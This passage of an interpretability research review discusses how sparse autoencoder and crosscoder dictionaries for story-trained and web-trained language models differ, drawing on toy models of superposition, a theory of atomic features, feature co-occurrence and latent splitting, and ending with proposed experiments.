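A crosscoder for a story-trained and a web-trained model would be easiest to train if both models had the same tokenizer. Otherwise, the researcher has to align the text. For SharedSAE's four models, 93% of the matching pieces were a single token in every model, so little was lost. The figure would be much lower with a SimpleStories model because its vocabulary is small. The models should also be similar in size. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on three models of different sizes, the early and late layers shared latents across all three, but the middle layers of the smallest model had largely separate ones.

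As with separate SAEs, the comparison text should come from both corpora, and the sample must be large enough to tell shared latents from those specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues looked for latents that only one model used on at least 0.1% of 20,000 tokens. When they increased the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of those latents were still specific to one model, 36% turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold.

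The crosscoder could also class a latent as shared when only the web-trained model has learned the feature. Both encoders contribute to the latent's activation, so the web-trained model alone might make a latent activate on HTML tags. The story-trained model still receives the tags' tokens as input, and its activations shift predictably in response, so the crosscoder could give the latent a direction in both models. Feeding the crosscoder only the story-trained model's activations would show whether that model can activate the latent by itself. This test also needs an untrained copy of the model as a control.

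The number of exclusive latents, like a matching rate, means little without a seed baseline. This baseline requires training one more crosscoder on two web-trained models and another on two story-trained models, with the models in each pair differing only in their seed. The researcher should also check whether latents exclusive to one model fire on the same tokens as latents exclusive to the other, since each such pair may be a single feature that the crosscoder has split.

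The exclusive latents that remain need causal tests. Jiralerspong and Bricken carry a latent's direction into the other model with a linear map trained separately from the crosscoder, strengthen it in both models, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A small story-trained model could produce nonsense whenever a researcher strengthens an unfamiliar direction. The effects would then differ, and the latent would get a high exclusivity score whether or not it was exclusive. Shared latents should therefore go through the same test, to check that their effects carry over.

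Removing a direction may work better in such small models. If the web-trained model uses an exclusive HTML latent, removing its direction should make predictions worse on pages with tags and barely change them on stories. Removing the corresponding direction from the story-trained model should have little effect on either. Even then, as Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, the result would apply only to a particular direction. The story-trained model could still represent the concept in a way that a linear map can't find.

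## Why a change of corpus should change some features and not others

A web-trained model's feature can lack a match in a story-trained model's dictionary for two reasons. The story-trained model may never have learned the feature because it didn't help predict stories. Or the model may have learned it, but the dictionary may lack it because it was rare in the text used to train the dictionary. Theory gives some idea of which features each explanation should apply to. None of the work below includes a story-trained model, so it provides only indirect evidence.

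### When a model learns a feature

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied small networks with artificial features. Each network receives a list x of n feature strengths, compresses it into m numbers and tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is absent with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises

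L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

averaged over inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a language model, this would correspond to how much the feature improves predictions.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network learned depended on sparsity. When all the features were always present, the network learned the two most important ones and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it learned four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it learned all five.

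The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Let the main feature have importance 1, the extra one importance I, and let each be present with probability p. If the network ignores the extra feature and always guesses its average, the loss is

I (p/3 − p²/4)

If it represents the two features in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the loss is

(1 + I) p²/6

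When I = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the loss is 0.010 if the network ignores the extra feature and 0.046 if it represents both features, so it should ignore the extra one. When p = 0.1, the losses are 0.0031 and 0.0018, so it should learn both.

By this account, a story-trained model gains nothing from a feature for HTML tags, however large the model is. It is harder to predict whether a web-trained model would learn a feature for openings such as "once upon a time", which occur on the web but very rarely. If such openings made up one in 100,000 tokens, a web sample as large as TinyStories would contain about 4,700 examples, and FineWeb about 150 million.

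Changing the corpus can also affect whether a network learns a feature whose own frequency stays the same. If the extra feature in the example is rare and has importance 0.1, the network should learn it only when the main feature is present less than about 18% of the time. A feature equally common in stories and web text could therefore be worth learning in only one of them, depending on what else occurs alongside it.

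Elhage and colleagues caution that it's very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from real language models. It examines factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often the two terms occurred together in the training text, the more likely the model was to represent the relation linearly, at every stage of training. This is a correlation, and a model could still know a fact that it doesn't represent linearly. But the result fits the idea that a story-trained model lacks features for things its stories hardly mention.

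### Ranking features by frequency

A model's dictionary may omit a feature that the model has learned. Suppose a web-trained model represents the six features below, and a researcher trains one dictionary for it on stories and another on web text. The rates are invented.

| Feature | Share of story tokens | Share of web tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of a sentence | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Name | 0.04 | 0.02 |
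| Emotion | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Story opening | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| HTML tag | 0 | 0.01 |
| Legal citation | 0 | 0.003 |

If each dictionary represents the most frequent features it has room for, a story dictionary with four latents would represent sentence ends, names, emotions and story openings. A web dictionary of the same size would represent sentence ends, names, HTML tags and legal citations, so the two would share only sentence ends and names.

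With five latents, the web dictionary gains emotion, and the two dictionaries share three features. The story dictionary's fifth latent has nothing left to represent. With six latents, the web dictionary also gains story openings, and the dictionaries share four features. The model is the same throughout. A larger web dictionary can recover the features that are common in stories, but a story dictionary of any size will have no latent for HTML tags.

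A feature's strength matters as well as its frequency, because SAEs minimise squared error. Doubling a feature's strength quadruples the error from leaving it out. If emotion were 1.5 times as strong as the other features, its weight on web text would be 0.002 × 1.5² = 0.0045. Emotion would then displace legal citations from the four-latent web dictionary, and the two dictionaries would share three features instead of two.

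### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a more careful version of this idea. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of M "atomic" features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ(x) is its strength on text x, which is never negative. At most K features are active at once. No combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, so each activation determines the strengths of its features.

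Peng and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this description is the only efficient one if the texts include every combination of K features at freely varying strengths. An exact dictionary sometimes needs at least K active latents, and one with fewer than M latents in total sometimes needs at least 2K. They illustrate this with a vocabulary that has a word for a tree by a sidewalk but none for a tree, so describing a tree on its own takes two words, one of which means "no sidewalk".

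Theorem 2 concerns dictionaries that are too small for all the features and that learn from one particular kind of text. If pᵢ is the frequency of feature i in that text, a dictionary with m latents recovers the feature whenever

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the combined frequency of all features except the m most frequent, and C is a constant. The theorem also assumes that each feature regularly occurs without each of the others, that exactly K are active at a time, and that their strengths vary over the whole range. The dictionary must allow K active latents, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

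The theorem doesn't guarantee that a dictionary with m latents includes the m most frequent features. In the example, a web dictionary with four latents leaves out emotion and story openings, so T(4), their combined frequency, is 0.00201. With C = 2, the threshold is 0.00402. Sentence ends, names and HTML tags are above the threshold, so the theorem guarantees them, but legal citations are below it. A dictionary with emotion in place of legal citations would leave out features with a combined frequency of 0.00301, only 1.5 times T(4). Its error could still be close enough to the best possible, so the theorem can't rule it out.

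The guarantee is weak for realistic sizes. If the frequency of the feature at rank i is proportional to 1/i², the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to the square root of m, which is on the order of 128 for 16,384 latents. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't tight. They used AI to prove the final versions of the theorems and provide versions in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

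Theorem 3 covers features that never occur alone, such as a "child" feature for sentence-ending periods, which is active only when the "parent" feature for periods is. It assumes families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has a separate latent that fires in the right places for each member of the family. The theorem doesn't promise the right directions, because

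z_P a_P + z_E a_E = (z_P + λz_E) a_P + z_E (a_E − λa_P)

for any λ. Here P is the period and E the end of a sentence. Both sides describe the same activation with the same two features active, but the direction for the end of a sentence differs. Two dictionaries could therefore agree on when this feature is present and still fail a test based on cosine similarity.

The theorem also requires both children to occur reasonably often. In stories where 98% of periods end sentences, the other child, a period that doesn't end a sentence, is almost absent. A dictionary trained on those stories may merge the period with the end of a sentence, even if the model represents them separately.

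### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors, and counted two latents as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. If small dictionaries recover the most frequent features, larger ones should contain them too. The results for Google's Gemini embedding model were:

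| Latents | Matched in a second seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

For 32,768 latents, changing the dictionary size lowered agreement only a little more than changing the seed did. This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain many of the latents in smaller ones.

Another test is closer to a comparison of stories and web text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one from datasets built on Wikipedia and one from other datasets. Depending on the pair, 26 to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. That baseline is easy to beat because those directions depend heavily on the mix of texts. A comparison of SAEs trained on the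 same text with different random seeds would be a more informative baseline, but the study has none at this size. Judging by the table, that baseline would probably lie between 54.5 and 87%, so the 26% figure almost certainly reflects some effect of the text.

The theory also predicts that the shared latents are frequent in both collections. Peng and colleagues scored each latent by the lower of its two frequencies, and a matched latent scored higher than an unmatched one about 84 to 93% of the time. However, Paulo and Belrose found that rare latents match less often even when only the seed changes. A better test would compare latents that are equally common in their own dictionary's text but differ in how common they are in the other text.

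Theorem 2 gives no value for C, so it doesn't predict any particular matching rate, and a low rate can't refute it. It also applies only to dictionaries for the same model. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share atomic features but give them different directions. When they compared the largest dictionaries for their two embedding models, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more, including one for trade tariffs and one for comments in source code. This partly supports the suggestion, but both models learned from broad text.

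### Features that occur together

A frequency ranking ignores correlations between features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that these correlations also affect a dictionary when it allows too few active latents. The experiment used artificial activations made from five features, with two active on average, and one feature tended to occur with the other four. An SAE with two active latents on average learned all five correctly. When the average was 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of the correlated feature, even though training had started from the correct solution.

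The SAE mixes features because doing so lowers its error. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average, but the SAE allowed only five. Its mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct latents. Features that tended not to occur together also affected each other's latents, with a negative sign.

Stories and web text could therefore give the same feature different directions. Suppose names often occur with emotions in stories and with legal citations on the web. The story dictionary's latent for names might then be

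name + 0.7 × emotion

and the web dictionary's

name + 0.7 × legal citation

If the three underlying directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the cosine similarity between the latents is 1/(1 + 0.7²) = 0.67. The latents would just miss a threshold of 0.7, even though the model has one direction for names and both dictionaries partly capture it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. Cho's GPT-2 dictionaries allowed 16, so mixing may explain part of the low matching rates between stories and web text. Repeating the comparison with more active latents would test this.

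### Do dictionaries contain the model's own features?

The atomic theory assumes that there is one correct list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that SAEs find such a list. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't break down into simpler ones).

To test completeness, they added latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones. Some of these latents lowered the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others raised it because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already represented, which was then counted twice. The atomic theory also predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete, so this result doesn't help decide between the two views.

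The evidence against atomic latents is a bigger challenge. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It described each direction as a sum of about four of 2,304 simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, had parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

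Leask and colleagues attribute such compound latents to the pressure for sparsity. Three colors and three shapes can be represented with six latents, two of which are active for each object. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent per object, so an SAE with enough latents may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

Theorem 1 rules out this solution only because it assumes that strengths vary freely. If blue and square always have strength 1, a single latent for blue squares reconstructs them perfectly. If blue has strength 1 and square 0.2, that latent's best reconstruction gives each a strength of 0.6, which leaves about 31% of the squared length unexplained. Whether the theorem applies to real text therefore depends largely on whether the features of that text vary in strength independently. A feature for being inside an HTML tag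 may be either on or off, with nothing in between, and then a dictionary could combine it with whatever usually accompanies it.

Peng and colleagues expect compound latents to break up once a dictionary has enough latents and allows enough of them to be active. The GPT-2 dictionaries had about 40 active latents per token, which may have been too few. But Peng and colleagues tested whole-text embeddings, not the residual stream of a language model, so their results don't show that the Einstein latent would break up. Training larger GPT-2 dictionaries with more active latents would test directly whether it does.

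If Leask and colleagues are right, the number of features that a story-trained and a web-trained model share depends on the size of the dictionaries, which they recommend choosing to suit the task. Some comparisons would still make sense. For example, a web-trained model's latents could combine HTML tags with other features in many ways, but a model trained on stories without HTML would be unlikely to learn any of these combinations.

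### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, one broad latent often splits into several narrow ones. In a related problem called absorption, a broad latent stops firing on inputs where a narrower one fires. Both seem to contradict the prediction that frequent features persist in larger dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues explain which features a dictionary learns by the number of latents available for a family of related features. Suppose a model has one direction for periods, another for periods that end a sentence, and a third for periods that don't. With one latent, a dictionary learns a mixture that fires on every period. With two, it learns "period and sentence end" and "period without sentence end", so no latent fires on all periods. With three, it can represent each feature separately, and one latent again fires on every period.

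Peng and colleagues found this pattern in latents for words that begin with "a". With 512 latents, the best latent for these words fired on 96% of words starting with "ab" and 99% of those starting with "as". With 2,048, the figures fell to 24% and 39%, because other latents fired on many of those words instead. With 131,072, they rose again to 95% and 98%. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that too few active latents caused much of the splitting.

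A change of corpus can cause the same problem without a change of size. If a few characters' names are very common in the stories, a story dictionary may learn a separate latent for each, and its general latent for names may not fire on them. The web dictionary's general latent for names would still fire on them, so the two general latents would correlate poorly on stories, although the model has the same feature for names in both cases.

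### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations predict different results if researchers train two dictionaries for each model, one on stories and one on web text. The table shows what to expect if frequency is the main influence.

| Language model | Dictionary corpus | Sentence end | HTML tag | Story opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story-trained | Stories | Present | Missing | Present |
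| Story-trained | Web text | Present | Missing | Only in a large dictionary |
| Web-trained | Stories | Present | Missing | Present if the model learned it |
| Web-trained | Web text | Present | Present | Only in a large dictionary |

Neither model's story dictionary would include a feature for HTML tags, so only the dictionaries trained on web text can show whether the story-trained model lacks one. If a feature for story openings is missing from the web-trained model's web dictionary but appears when the dictionary is made larger or trained on stories, the model had the feature all along. Kissane and colleagues saw this pattern with refusal, where training the SAE on chats gave a much better latent for the same chatbot.

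If a simple latent for HTML tags did appear in the story-trained model's web dictionary, it would need the same checks as a crosscoder latent: a comparison with an untrained copy of the model and a test of the effect of removing its direction.

Researchers could also train copies of one model on stories mixed with increasing shares of web pages, and train all the dictionaries on the same mixed text. Any change in the HTML latent beyond the seed baseline would then come from the models. The toy networks switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to learning it, so the latent might appear suddenly once the share of web pages passes some threshold. Keeping the model fixed and varying the dictionary's text in the same steps would show how much web text a dictionary needs before it learns the latent.
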